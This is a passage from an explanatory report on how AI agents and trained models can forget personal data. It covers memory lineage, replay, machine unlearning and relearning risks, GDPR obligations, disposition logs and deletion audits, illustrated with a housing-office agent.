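With Linera added to Mem0, the attacker found no secrets, but only one of the 11 memories survived. Mem0 shows the model the last ten messages whenever it extracts facts, so nearly everything written after the forgotten messages counted as derived from them.

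### How much else disappears?

A derived memory survives only if the office forgets none of its sources. If the office forgets a random share *p* of all messages, a memory written from *f* of them survives with probability

(1 − *p*)^*f*.

For *p* = 1%, a memory with 4 sources survives with probability 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961, so the agent loses about 3.9% of such memories. With 100 sources, the probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366, and the agent loses about 63%.

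The measured losses were close to the formula's predictions. Memories written from four messages at a time had an average of 3.8 sources, and 3.8% of these memories disappeared. Memories written from whole sessions had an average of 181.5 sources, because each earlier summary that the model read added its own sources, and 73.0% of these memories disappeared. If every memory had 181.5 sources, the formula would predict a loss of 84%, but some had far fewer, and averaging the formula over the actual source counts gives 77.2%.

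Real requests might erase fewer memories than the formula predicts, because they are not random. An applicant who wants the office to forget her sister's divorce will probably name several messages from the same conversation, and these share many of their descendants. But in a run with a smaller model, forgetting even a single message erased 58 derived memories on average.

### Rewriting memories and writing from less

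Ameur and colleagues tested two remedies. The agent can rewrite lost memories from the messages that remain, or write every memory from a small context from the start. To measure the effect, they asked questions whose evidence had survived and scored each answer's word overlap with the correct one.

| | Whole sessions | Four messages at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer score before any deletion | 27.8 | 31.8 |
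| After forgetting 1% of messages | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| After rewriting the lost memories | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| Parts of the conversations rewritten | 169 sessions | 57 windows |

Rewriting restored the scores in both cases and took 19 minutes for the 169 sessions on one graphics processor. Small contexts are the better default because they prevent most of the loss and gave better answers even before any deletion. However, the model copied 68 of the 71 secrets word for word when it worked from four messages, compared with 60 when it summarised sessions, so an office that switched to small contexts without tracking lineage could make its deletions less effective. Facts from separate windows also stay separate, so the housing agent would have to connect the applicant's rent with her sister's income when it answers a question.

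An office that deletes its chats early and keeps only the summaries can't rewrite a summary to remove what came from one chat, because it no longer has the other chats to work from.

The new version may also be wrong. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested how well models update stored values after the underlying records or definitions change. Some values followed a rule set by the user, such as a list of "important contacts" based on the number of recent meetings. When such a value changed, each of four open models recalculated it correctly in at most 25% of cases, while exact code was right in at least 91%. A newer Claude model was almost as accurate as exact code when it could see every relevant record. The housing office should therefore use ordinary code to recalculate benefit amounts and household sizes, and use the model for prose.

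### Replay and withdrawal

An agent can return to the moment before it saw an item and repeat its work without it, instead of tracing what the item influenced. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) developed a method for doing this, selective replay, in *Forgetting Without Restarting*. The software records every input and saves checkpoints. If an item arrived at step *τ* of a *T*-step session, the software restores the state just before *τ* and repeats *T* − *τ* + 1 steps. For an item that arrived at step 90 of 100, it repeats 11 steps.

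Yao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can take fewer steps than replay to reproduce the state of an agent that never saw the item. This is because, as in the argument for the sound rule, anything the model wrote after reading the item could depend on it. In their tests, replay reprocessed 133 tokens on average, compared with 1,235 for restarting the session. The 133-token figure assumes the software knows which later steps did not depend on the item. A restart that reused stored computations reprocessed 202 tokens.

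One test measured agents' actions rather than their written output. A user had ruled out one of two similar providers and then withdrawn that preference. After the software deleted the preference from memory, the agent still avoided that provider every time and never gave the reason. When the software removed the original statement from the session but kept the agent's summaries, the agent avoided the provider in 80% of episodes. After replay, the rate was 32%, the same as for an agent that had never been given the preference.

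Replay suits a single session in which someone has pasted a password or hidden instructions have entered from a web page. It is much less suited to a months-long benefit case, because the applicant might have written different messages if the agent had replied differently, and the office can't unsend a letter. Ameur and colleagues point out that replay also leaves the old text on the disk.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) withdraws memories without encrypting them. It first makes a memory and everything derived from it unavailable to the agent. It then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources, tests the results, and returns only the memories that pass. Six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected memories available to the agent, while MemoRepair left none.

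That result required complete lineage. Removing 1% of the links at random left 17.7% of the affected memories available, because one missing link can hide everything further down the chain. Linera has a similar weakness, since a memory's key doesn't depend on an unrecorded parent.

MemoRepair was also much less successful at rebuilding memories than Ameur and colleagues were at rewriting them. After deletions, it could return only 22.4% of the candidate memories in one benchmark and 5.1% in the other. Many of the others, such as stored answers, could not be produced without the deleted item, whereas a conversation summary usually has plenty of other material to draw on.

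Withdrawn text stays on the disk, where a thief could read it. Withdrawal is therefore a poor response to a valid erasure request from the sister, but a good way to keep memories from the agent during a legal hold. Restoring a backup could undo the withdrawal, and *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this. Each source has a counter, and each derived memory stores the counter values of its sources. Withdrawing a source raises its counter, so memories derived from it fail a check the next time the agent tries to read them. The current counters are kept outside the backups, so restoring a backup does not reset them. Hu and colleagues have not yet built the system.

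An office that destroys keys may also have stronger evidence of erasure than a deletion receipt, which only records that a deletion took place.

### Sources that expire at different times

A retention schedule eventually deletes almost everything, so it affects far more derived memories than individual deletion requests do. Suppose the applicant asks about visitor parking and then about her claim in the same session. Under its schedule, the housing office keeps the parking question for one year and the claim messages until five years after the case closes. The agent writes one summary from all of these messages.

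After a year, the software destroys the key to the parking question. Under the sound rule, this also makes the summary unreadable, although the office must keep its claim records for years longer. If the software instead keeps the summary as long as its longest-lived source, the office holds any parking information in it for longer than allowed. Giving each note the strictest limits of its sources, as ClawMMU also does, protects privacy but loses the summary early, which is a violation if a law requires the office to keep it.

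If 10% of messages are short-lived and the agent draws on a random mixture, the survival formula gives a memory with 4 sources a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of having no short-lived sources. For a memory with 100 sources, the chance is about one in 38,000. An agent that summarises whole sessions would lose almost all its summaries when the short-lived messages expired.

The office should therefore write memories separately for each retention class. Before the agent writes to lasting memory, the application sorts the new messages by class and calls the model once for each class, showing it only items from that class. If the retention period depends on when a case closes, the application also separates the cases. The claim summary then derives only from claim messages, which all expire on the same day. The office could also encrypt each case under one key and destroy that key when the five years end,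 using lineage keys only for deletion requests that arrive before then.

The call that answers the applicant should be separate from the calls that write memories, because an answer may need information from several classes. The answers are harder to separate because the model usually writes each one after reading the whole conversation. Under the sound rule, a reply about the claim therefore also descends from the parking question. Starting a new session when the subject changes would avoid most of these links. But if the applicant writes "I moved in with my sister in March, and where can she park?", the office has to keep the whole message as claim evidence or split it before the agent reads it.

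## How do memory rules and machine unlearning fit together?

Linera can make every stored copy of a message unreadable by destroying a key, but this doesn't affect a model already trained on the message. If the housing office sends a year of chats to a supplier to improve its agent's model, details of the sister's divorce may end up in the weights, and an expiry job can't delete them from there. Researchers in machine unlearning try to remove the influence of particular training data from a model's weights.

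### Why the weights have no row to delete

During training, a program measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text and slightly adjusts the model's billions of weights to improve the prediction. It then adjusts the same weights again for the next text. The effect of one message is therefore spread across the model and mixed with the effects of all the other training text, and no index lists which weights hold which fact.

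*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) concludes that nobody can cleanly find and delete a single training example from a model's weights. People can search and edit the training set like a database, but this helps only before training starts.

### Retraining on split data

The most reliable way to remove a message is to delete it from the training set and train a new model from scratch. Doing this for every request would cost far too much with a large model. In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues published a cheaper method called SISA, which works in four steps:

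1. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each.
2. Within a shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint before each new slice.
3. To answer a question, the software combines the answers of all the models, for example by majority vote.
4. To delete an item, the developer returns to the checkpoint before the item's slice and retrains only that shard's model, without the item.

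This is called exact unlearning, because the deleted item had no part in training the final models. With 20 shards of equal size, one request affects at most 5% of the data. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate, since ten requests spread at random would affect an average of 20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 8 shards. An office could reduce this number by grouping data by expiry date, so that one shard holds everything due to expire in 2030.

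Each model in SISA learns from less data, which can make it less accurate. Developers also have to plan for the method from the start. Bogen and colleagues note that developers cannot apply such methods to a finished model like Llama 3 405B, and that the methods are very expensive for generative models.

### Training a model to forget

Approximate unlearning takes the finished model and trains it further. According to Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, most methods minimise a sum of this form:

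total loss = λ₁ × forget loss + λ₂ × retain loss.

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at producing the targeted text. The retain loss rises if the model gets worse at other things. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two losses.

The simplest forget loss reverses ordinary training and keeps lowering the probability of the targeted text. This loss has no minimum, so long training can ruin the model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), one of eight methods tested by Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, avoids the problem with a loss that can't fall below zero. Let *r* be the probability that the model now gives the targeted text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The NPO forget loss for that text is then

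(2/β) × log(1 + *r*^β),

where β is a setting, 0.1 in that study. At the start *r* is 1, and as it falls, training pushes less hard. The strength of the push is 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β), which is 1 at the start. Once the text has become ten billion times less likely, *r*^β is 0.1 and the push is down to about 0.18.

Singh and colleagues' own method, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions about the targeted facts while keeping its other answers close to the original ones. Its training loss is bounded and changes the model only slightly at first, which helps preserve the model's other abilities.

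### Do forgotten facts come back?

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning with 200 invented authors and 20 questions and answers about each, so a model could have learned about them only from that data. A method has to make the model forget some of the authors, ideally until it behaves like a model that never trained on them. None of the methods in the original study did this effectively.

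*MUSE* tested unlearning methods on real text (the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles) against six criteria. Three cover what someone who asks for deletion wants, which is for the model not to repeat the text, answer questions about it or reveal that it was in the training data. The other three cover what the company running the model wants, which is for it to keep its other abilities and cope with both large deletions and repeated requests. Most of the methods reduced repetition and knowledge of the text to some extent, but only one avoided severe leaks about what was in the training data. The methods often damaged other abilities and handled repeated requests badly, which would be a serious problem for an office that receives a few erasure requests every week.

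Singh and colleagues later wrote 15 paraphrases of each question, also tried them after a few unrelated questions and answers, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model never answered correctly. Compared with asking once, this raised the measured recall of "forgotten" facts by up to 43%. It also raised the original model's score by 31%, so much of the increase probably came from giving the model more chances to answer.

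Hostile questions recover more unlearned information than plain ones. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested four unlearning methods that scored above 0.91 on TOFU's main measure and found that the models still leaked information in 72.8% to 84.3% of hostile tests. The rate before unlearning was 87.5%. Plain questions in other languages produced leaks 2.95% of the time. The hostile tests covered only two invented authors, and a person who checked ten of the automatic judgements agreed with seven.

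Forgotten facts can also return by accident when a developer keeps training the model on harmless data. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget the full names of some invented authors, then trained it on one of two sets of text. The first set had other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in the same sentence form as the forgotten questions. The second set restored the forgotten names much more effectively. After 50 steps of the simplest unlearning method, training on the first set restored nothing, while training on the second restored names within a few steps.

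Yoon and colleagues attribute this to unlearning having mostly suppressed the standard wording, "The full name of the author is...", and the names themselves much less. Once the wording became likely again, the names returned too. In their test, when the questions were paraphrased before unlearning, no names returned after 50 unlearning steps, and the model's answers about the other authors were damaged less.

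This finding is worrying for an office because agents write formulaic notes. A supplier might make a model forget "Lives with sister since March" and then train it on the next year's notes. Hundreds of those notes would have the form "Lives with ... since ...", and they could bring the fact back even if none of them mentioned the sister.

Other tests also found that unlearning is vulnerable to further training. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that, after attempts to remove hazardous biology knowledge, nearly all of it returned within 200 training steps. None of the methods it tested withstood this. A company that controls the weights could reapply the unlearning update after each round of training, but it would have to keep an update computed from the data it had promised to delete. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that, in a 2024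 study by Deeb and Roger, training on some of the forgotten facts led to recovery rates above 88% on the others.

JensUn is the most encouraging exception. After 400 unlearning steps, the model recovered little of the forgotten material when Singh and colleagues trained it on unrelated topics, and little or nothing when they gave it part of that material. Retraining without the data is still safer. In the image-model tests in *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), training on the remaining data revived forgotten material in most unlearned models, but not in a model retrained from scratch.

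### Removing data and suppressing answers

Bogen and colleagues argue that the word "unlearning" covers two aims. Removal means that a piece of data has no influence on the model's weights. Suppression means that the model, or the software around it, doesn't reveal certain information. Achieving one of these aims does not achieve the other.

A filter that blocks every answer about the sister suppresses the information but leaves it in the weights, so it may not be enough if a law requires the office to remove her data from training. A model retrained without her messages might still guess correctly about her by combining what it learned from similar families with details that a user types into the prompt. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because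 the training set included people's holiday photographs from Disney parks.

They conclude that unlearning can't guarantee what a model will produce or how people will use it, and they doubt the methods will improve much soon. They recommend that courts and regulators decide what counts as a reasonable effort in each area of law.

One answer to this argument is that the law sometimes requires only suppression. The EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that Google had to hide certain search results about a person from users in the EU, but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. Many people who ask for deletion mainly want to stop others from finding the information, and a good filter would do that. This answer is weaker when the company never had the right to use the person's data.

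The other, technical answer is to train a model to keep most of its facts in a database, because facts stored in the weights can't be edited like database entries. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) introduced such a design. Its successor, *Co-LMLM* (2026), passed TOFU's forgetting test by removing entries from the database, without damaging the model's other abilities. This result supports part of Bogen and colleagues' argument, since the method works by keeping the facts out of the weights from the start.

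### When data protection law reaches the weights

The GDPR's right to erasure applies to a model only if the model contains personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board said that regulators must decide this case by case. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract those data from it, or obtain them through queries, intentionally or not, is insignificant. The test considers all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. A model would have trouble passing if persistent questioning could still recover personal data it was supposed to have unlearned.

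CNIL (2025), the French data protection authority, takes the opinion to mean that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data, because they can memorise it. In its July 2025 recommendations, CNIL explains how developers should analyse and document whether their model is covered. It also suggests adding robust filters to the surrounding system to prevent the processing of personal data. CNIL is helping to build PANAME, a software library for testing whether a model processes such data.

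A regulator can also order a company to delete a model. The Board's opinion mentions this as a possible measure when a company developed a model with unlawfully processed data, if deleting part of the dataset is not possible and the order is proportionate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has imposed such orders. In 2021, it settled with Everalbum, a photo app company that it accused of keeping the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without parental permission.

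These orders punish unlawful collection or retention, so they don't mean that a company must delete a model whenever one of its training items expires. But the Everalbum case shows that a company can lose its models after breaking a promise to delete data. If Everalbum had deleted the photos on time and kept them out of training, it would have had a much stronger claim to keep its models.

### From memory to training set

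A forgetting policy is much easier to carry out if an agent's memories never enter a training set, and the agent usually doesn't need them there. It can look up a note about an applicant's household when it handles her claim, and the office can correct or delete that note the same day. Training on real chats might still teach a model to deal better with confused or upset applicants, so some offices will want to do it. The software should make this a separate decision, with a check at the point where data leaves the memory store.

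That check should start with the purpose, because "improving a model" is different from "deciding a housing benefit claim". In the office's table of approved reuses, the entry for model training should be "no" until someone has made a case for using a particular set of data.

In its *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* of 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said that several global technology companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained through agents and similar tools. The companies committed not to do so after discussions with the regulator. The Commission considers such training a serious intrusion on both users and non-users and says that it "is not compliant with the GDPR".

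The statement is especially relevant to people like the sister. If a user connects an agent to her email, the agent may read messages from everyone who writes to her, without their knowledge. Several companies also made commitments about health data and other sensitive data, which they may use for training only in full compliance with the GDPR. The regulator did not name the companies or explain its legal reasoning in detail. Its statement covers only training, so an agent may still be able to store a private message as a memory, subject to the usual rules on purpose and retention.

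If a set of memories passes the purpose check, the office also needs a lineage record of what went into training. The record should list each item's identifier and expiry date, the version of the training set, and every model trained on it, including later models built from those models, but it shouldn't contain the text of the items. Without this record, the office can't tell whether an erasure request affects a model. Bogen and colleagues point out that training sets are rarely organised by the person or account the data came from, which makes such requests difficult to carry out.

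Under the sound rule for lineage, a model is derived from every item in its training set. If the office trained a model on 100,000 messages and later had to erase a random 0.01% of all messages, the chance that none of the training messages were among them would be 0.9999^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000. A strict rule that a derived item must be deleted when any of its sources is deleted would therefore require deleting almost every model trained on memories. The office can avoid this by training only on material that identifies nobody, such as the agent's general rules about claims once a person has checked them, or on invented conversations.

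### Cleaning the memory and the weights together

If personal facts are in both an agent's memory and its weights, deleting them from only one may not last. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem backflow. After a fact is deleted from memory, the agent can still produce it from its weights and save it again. If the fact was deleted only from the weights, the agent can find it in an old summary, and later training can put it back into the weights.

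The Synchronized Backflow Unlearning method starts with the agent's memory. The software adds the targeted memories to a blocklist, so that searches skip them immediately, then follows their lineage to find and remove summaries and other derived memories. Next, it trains the model further. On questions it should still answer, the model learns the correct answers. On the targeted questions, training pushes its output towards that of a model with random weights, which makes it uncertain instead of confidently wrong. The memories have to be removed first because the agent could otherwise retrieve the old information during training and learn it again.

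Wang and colleagues tested this on a medical model with eight billion weights and a memory of 2,000 entries. They wanted the system to forget 100 exam questions. In the table, a privacy score of 1 means an attacker can't tell whether those questions were in the training data.

| What the researchers cleaned | Correct on targeted questions | Correct on other questions | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|
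| Nothing | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.727 |
| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.758 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.834 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.895 |

Cleaning the weights accounted for most of the drop in accuracy, and cleaning both gave the best privacy score. The model still answered 73% of the targeted questions correctly, but this is hard to interpret because a medical model can work out many exam answers from general knowledge. A fact about one family would be a better test. The method is defined as removing everything derived from a targeted memory, but its software keeps entries that other memories also support, so some of the deleted information could survive in them.

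*Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) calls it an open problem to extend such guarantees to all of an agent's summaries, indexes, learned skills, backups and weights. It also describes how unlearning itself creates a risk. Someone who can query a model before and after a deletion can infer more about who was in the training data than someone who can query only the original. If the office's supplier released a new version after each erasure request, comparing the versions could help identify the person who made the request.

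If a model can still produce a fact after it is deleted, it helps to know whether the fact comes from the weights or the database. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, separated these sources in a model that keeps its facts in a database. They asked each question three times: with the full database, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and the database switched off. A correct answer in the last case must come from the weights or from a guess. If, after the deletion, the model is right only when the database is on, the remaining entries must have helped.

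In 12,228 tests with the database off, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time. With the database on, it gave the answer in 0.7% of tests on the original database and 13.6% on one that researchers had filled with closely related entries. After they deleted the capital of the United States, for example, an entry on the seat of the US government could still lead the model to answer "Washington". Before any deletion, the model had answered about a third of the questions on the second database correctly, so roughly two-fifths of those correct answers survived.

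These were public facts about countries, politicians and sport, and most agents run on ordinary models that hold far more in their weights. Still, the result suggests that moving facts out of the weights isn't enough to forget them completely.

### Can a retention period bind a trained model?

An office can apply a retention period to a model by giving the model its own end date. Removing one item from the model while keeping everything else is much harder. The office has four main options when a training item reaches the end of its period or someone has a valid claim to erasure.

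| Option | Is the item's influence gone from the weights? | How soon it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the item | Yes, in the new model | At the next training cycle | Cost, and the old model stays in use until then |
| Unlearn by further training | Uncertain | Within hours or days | The item may return after later training |
| Filter the output | No | Almost immediately | The filter has to recognise what it blocks |
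| Retire the model | Yes, once every copy is gone | On the chosen date | The office loses everything else the model learned |

Regular retraining is the closest equivalent to a retention schedule. The developer can leave all the expired items out of the next version at once, which costs much less than retraining for each one. But if the office retrains every January, a chat that expires in February stays in the weights for another eleven months. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has one month to act on an erasure request, or three if requests are complex or numerous, so even a quarterly cycle would often be too slow when the model contains personal data.

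A filter can cover the interval, but software that blocks mentions of the sister's divorce needs some record of the divorce. Saleh and colleagues avoided storing the secret in their memory filter by keeping only a code computed from it with a secret key. That filter recognised only the exact string, so it would miss "she and her husband split up". Filters also don't help once other people have downloaded the model's weights, because those people can run the model without the filter.

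Retiring a model works only if the office also deletes its checkpoints and backups and deals with any models trained from it or on its answers. A legal hold may delay the deletion. If an applicant claims that the model misjudged her case, the office might need to keep that version as evidence while preventing agents from using it.

The office can prevent most of these conflicts by setting the model's retirement date before training and using only items that expire after that date. Suppose it trains a model in January 2028 and plans to retire it at the end of that year, and claim records expire five years after a case closes. Records from a case that closed in March 2025 expire in March 2030, so they could be used for training if they also passed the purpose check. Records from a case that closed in June 2023 expire in June 2028, while the model is still in use, so the software should leave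 them out.

This rule handles scheduled expiry but not erasure requests, which can arrive at any time. The supplier could limit their effect by leaving the main model unchanged and training a small add-on for each group of cases. Each add-on is a separate file of extra weights that the software loads with the model. If someone's data had to be erased, the supplier would delete her group's add-on and train a replacement without her records. The main model would never have learned from those records unless someone had merged the add-on into it.

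## How could anyone check that an agent followed its retention rules?

Suppose the sister asks the housing office to prove that its agent has forgotten her divorce. The office could show her its retention schedule as evidence that it has a suitable policy, a log entry for the deletion as evidence that its software carried out the policy, or a test in which the agent failed to produce the fact as evidence that the information is gone. An office can do well on one of these and badly on the others. For instance, OpenSearch's clean-up job never runs on some installations, so an office could have an excellent policy and still delete nothing.

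### Is there a suitable policy?

Records inspectors work largely from documents and interviews. The US National Archives can inspect a federal agency's records programme, and it has agencies assess themselves every year. An inspector of an AI agent would ask for a list of everything it stores, find the retention schedule entry for each kind of item, and check that someone with authority approved the entry. The most likely gap is a store that nobody listed, such as a search index or a supplier's logs, because the schedule can look complete without it.

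ISO 15489 sets out principles for managing records, including documenting disposal and monitoring whether the rules work. It is guidance, so organisations can't be certified against it, but they can be certified against ISO/IEC 27701, which covers managing personal data. A certificate applies only to the activities it lists, so an office that buys an agent should ask whether those include the agent's memory. Even if they do, the certificate is evidence about the supplier's procedures and doesn't show whether the agent followed the rules for any particular note.

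Data protection authorities can investigate a single organisation or survey many at once. In 2025, 32 authorities in Europe examined how organisations handle the right to erasure, and the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) combines their findings. Most of the authorities used a questionnaire to gather facts. Nine opened or continued formal investigations, and each of these nine looked at only three to nine organisations.

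Almost two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average". The true level may be lower, because only 764 of the 7,943 organisations they contacted replied. The EDPB lists lack of a procedure and fear of an investigation among the possible reasons for not replying. Only some authorities compared the answers with internal documents.

Retention periods were a recurring problem. One organisation could not tell which period applied to which activity, so it applied the longest one to everything. Others had no structured way to decide whether they still needed a person's data and left the decision to individual employees. The better organisations kept a "data deletion matrix" listing each type of data with its legal basis and retention period. An agent's retention schedule could take the same form.

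Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many organisations excluded them from erasure requests without giving a reason, or waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one. The EDPB accepts that editing a backup is sometimes unwise, since an organisation may need it intact after an attack. An organisation that leaves a backup unedited for this reason should keep track of erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores. The board may still issue guidance on what erasure "without undue delay" means for backups.

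Most of the organisations had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, so an auditor who looked only at how they handled requests would have nothing to examine at most of them. Scheduled deletion needs its own check, and failing to delete data on time can lead to a fine. Finland's authority fined a parking enforcement company €75,000, which a court reduced to €70,000, partly because the company had kept personal data it no longer needed.

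### A log of what the software destroyed

The EDPB recommends that organisations verify erasure and be able to demonstrate it. Among the best practices it found is software that automatically records each deletion. For an agent, this could be a disposition log with one row for every item destroyed. The example below is for a note from a closed benefit claim.

| Field | Example | What an auditor can check |
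|---|---|---|
| Item identifier | A random code | The item is no longer in any store |
| Class | Extracted fact, benefit claim | The class matches the agent's task |
| Trigger | Case code 7719 closed on 14 March 2029 | The date matches the case system |
| Rule applied | Schedule version 3, five years | The rule was in force at the time |
| Holds checked | 15 March 2034, 02:00, none found | The check came before the deletion |
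| Time destroyed | 15 March 2034, 02:04 | The deletion was neither early nor late |
| Stores cleared | Profile, search index, change history | The list of stores is complete |

The log contains none of the note's text. The identifier should be random, because a code like "sister-divorce-2026" would preserve the fact that the office deleted. An auditor can use the case code to confirm the closing date while the case is still in the case system. After the case is removed, the code no longer matches any record there.

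An auditor can check these rows by arithmetic, but they cover only what the software deleted. To find what the software missed, the office also needs a count of what the agent wrote. Every item should be in a store, in an archive, or listed in the disposition log. Suppose the agent wrote 250,000 items in a year, the stores hold 180,000 of them and the log lists 69,400. If none went to an archive, 600 items are unaccounted for. Someone may have deleted them by hand, or a tool may have moved them to a place the software doesn't track.

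The office could alter the log to hide a mistake. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, makes this harder by linking the rows of its audit log. It computes a hash for each row, a fixed-length code that changes with any change to its input. The input includes the previous row's hash, so anyone who edits or removes a row breaks the chain from that point on. But an administrator could rewrite the whole log and recompute every hash. To detect this, someone has to regularly store the latest hash where the administrator can't change it.

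### Why a plain hash can reveal a secret

A developer might also want the log to include a hash of the deleted text, so that the software can recognise the text if a backup restores it. The text can't be calculated from its hash, but anyone who has the hash can test a guess by hashing it and comparing the two hashes.

Someone can easily recover short text from its hash by hashing every possible value and looking for a match. A five-digit door code has only 100,000 possible values. French mobile numbers start with 06 or 07 followed by eight digits, which gives 200 million possibilities, and one graphics card can compute billions of common hashes per second. Anyone who copied a log containing a plain hash of the sister's phone number could therefore recover the number. Formulaic notes are vulnerable too, since "Lives with sister since March" has few plausible variants. Adding random characters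 before hashing doesn't help much if the log stores those characters next to the hash.

A keyed hash, such as HMAC, also takes a secret key as input, so a thief who has only the log can't test guesses. Saleh and colleagues used one in the memory filter that recognised a deleted secret. Whoever has the key can still test guesses, so the office should store the key away from the log and destroy it once the office no longer needs to recognise the text. The random identifier is often enough to recognise a deleted item, because an item restored from a backup normally keeps the same identifier.

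### Proof of deletion is also a record

The disposition log is evidence of what the office did, so it is a record and needs a retention period. It is also personal data as long as its case codes can still be traced to people. Keeping the log forever would contradict the policy it is meant to show compliance with.

*MMLA* (2026), a design for agents that learn through memory, includes a proof that a system of fixed size can't remember an unlimited number of deletions forever. A system with *B* bits of storage has at most 2^*B* different states, so after enough deletions, two different histories must leave it in the same state, and it can't tell them apart. Any promise to remember deletions therefore needs either a limit, such as a time window, or an outside ledger that can grow.

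The office should keep the log until the oldest backup has expired, the next audit is over and the deadline for complaints has passed. If backups last 90 days and auditors come every two years, three years might be enough. After that, the office could keep only monthly totals for each class.

Destroying the log creates another deletion to record, but the office can keep that record indefinitely because an entry like "Disposition log for March 2034 destroyed, 5,210 rows" identifies nobody. *aiAuthZ* instead erases the contents of expired rows and keeps the rows themselves, which leaves the chain intact. An office that also wants to remove the rows could start a new chain every month and destroy each old chain as a whole.

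### What a deletion receipt can prove

A disposition log is for the office and its auditors, but a deletion receipt covers a particular request, and the office can also give it to the person who made that request. ForgetAgent, a system that Ameur and colleagues describe briefly, deletes an item from several layers of an agent's memory and then issues a receipt. They count it among the methods that rely on the store behaving honestly after deletion.

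*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) gives more detail about how its receipts work:

1. The software lists every registered store that must delete the item.
2. It saves a marker that the item is due for deletion.
3. Each store deletes its copy and returns a proof.
4. The software searches the stores again to confirm that the item is absent.
5. It seals the receipt with a keyed hash, and marks the deletion complete only if every store passed.

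The search in step 4 would catch a store that reported success but kept the data, but it covers only the registered stores. Backups and copies on other machines are outside the system's scope, so a receipt can be marked complete while the data remains in a backup.

The seal protects the receipt against later changes by someone without the key, but not against the operator, whose own installation supplies the key. A dishonest operator could copy the sister's file, run the deletion and issue a valid receipt. *MMLA* notes that receipts in general don't establish that their contents are true or that the code that produced them was correct. The sister would also need the key to verify a keyed seal herself, and she could then use it to forge one. A digital signature would solve that problem, since anyone can check it with a public key, but the operator could still sign a false statement.

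Some deletion certificates also don't guarantee that anything was deleted. *What a Deletion Certificate Covers, and Where It Expires* (2026) studies a type of memory in which some stored entries have no effect on current results. The system can certify that removing such an entry would change nothing today, but if the entry stays in storage, adding another one later can make it active again. An office should therefore not accept a certificate of "no current influence" in place of deletion.

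### Looking for overdue items

An auditor can also search the agent's stores directly for items that should have been deleted. Checking every item may be impractical, but a random sample can put an upper bound on how many are overdue.

Suppose an auditor draws 300 items at random and none is overdue. If a share *r* of all items were overdue, the chance of this result would be (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. Setting it to 5% gives

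*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If an auditor draws 300 items at random and none is overdue for deletion, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the items are overdue. If one of the 300 is overdue, that limit rises to about 1.6%. When none of the sampled items is overdue, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of draws, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 draws.

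In a store with a million items, even a 1% overdue rate means 10,000 overdue notes, and these may be concentrated in one class. If medical letters make up 1% of the store, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them, far too few to judge that class. The auditor should take a separate sample from each sensitive class.

The result applies only to the stores the auditor sampled. If the office gives access to the profile and the session history but not to the supplier's logs, every record in those logs could be overdue. The auditor should also be the one to select the random sample, using a complete listing of the store rather than a list the office prepared.

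An auditor should count items without a trigger date as errors. A note saved without a case number, for example, can never become overdue, so an auditor who skipped such notes would miss one of the most likely failures. To detect items that the software destroyed too early, the auditor has to pick cases whose records should still exist and look for those records, because a sample of the store includes only items that are still there.

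### Automating the checks

AEPD argues that an organisation must automate the supervision of its processing at least as much as the processing itself. The argument is strong for an agent's memory, because an annual inspection could find an error in the retention schedule after the agent had applied it to 250,000 items, and nobody can restore records that the agent destroyed too early.

The regulator suggests "golden testing", in which staff run a fixed set of inputs through the system and compare the results with known correct answers. The housing office could load 50 invented notes with different classes, closing dates and holds into a test copy of the system, set its clock forward six years, and compare the notes that remain with those that should. It can repeat the test whenever a supplier updates the model or changes the terms of its service.

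The office could also recalculate the dates in the disposition log every night and alert someone if a row has a wrong date or a missing hold check. These checks may miss a store if the same developer wrote the deletion job and its test, since both could omit it. AEPD also warns against adding measures without evidence that they work, which it calls "security theatre", and recommends that organisations relying on human supervision audit it regularly.

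### Testing whether the information is gone

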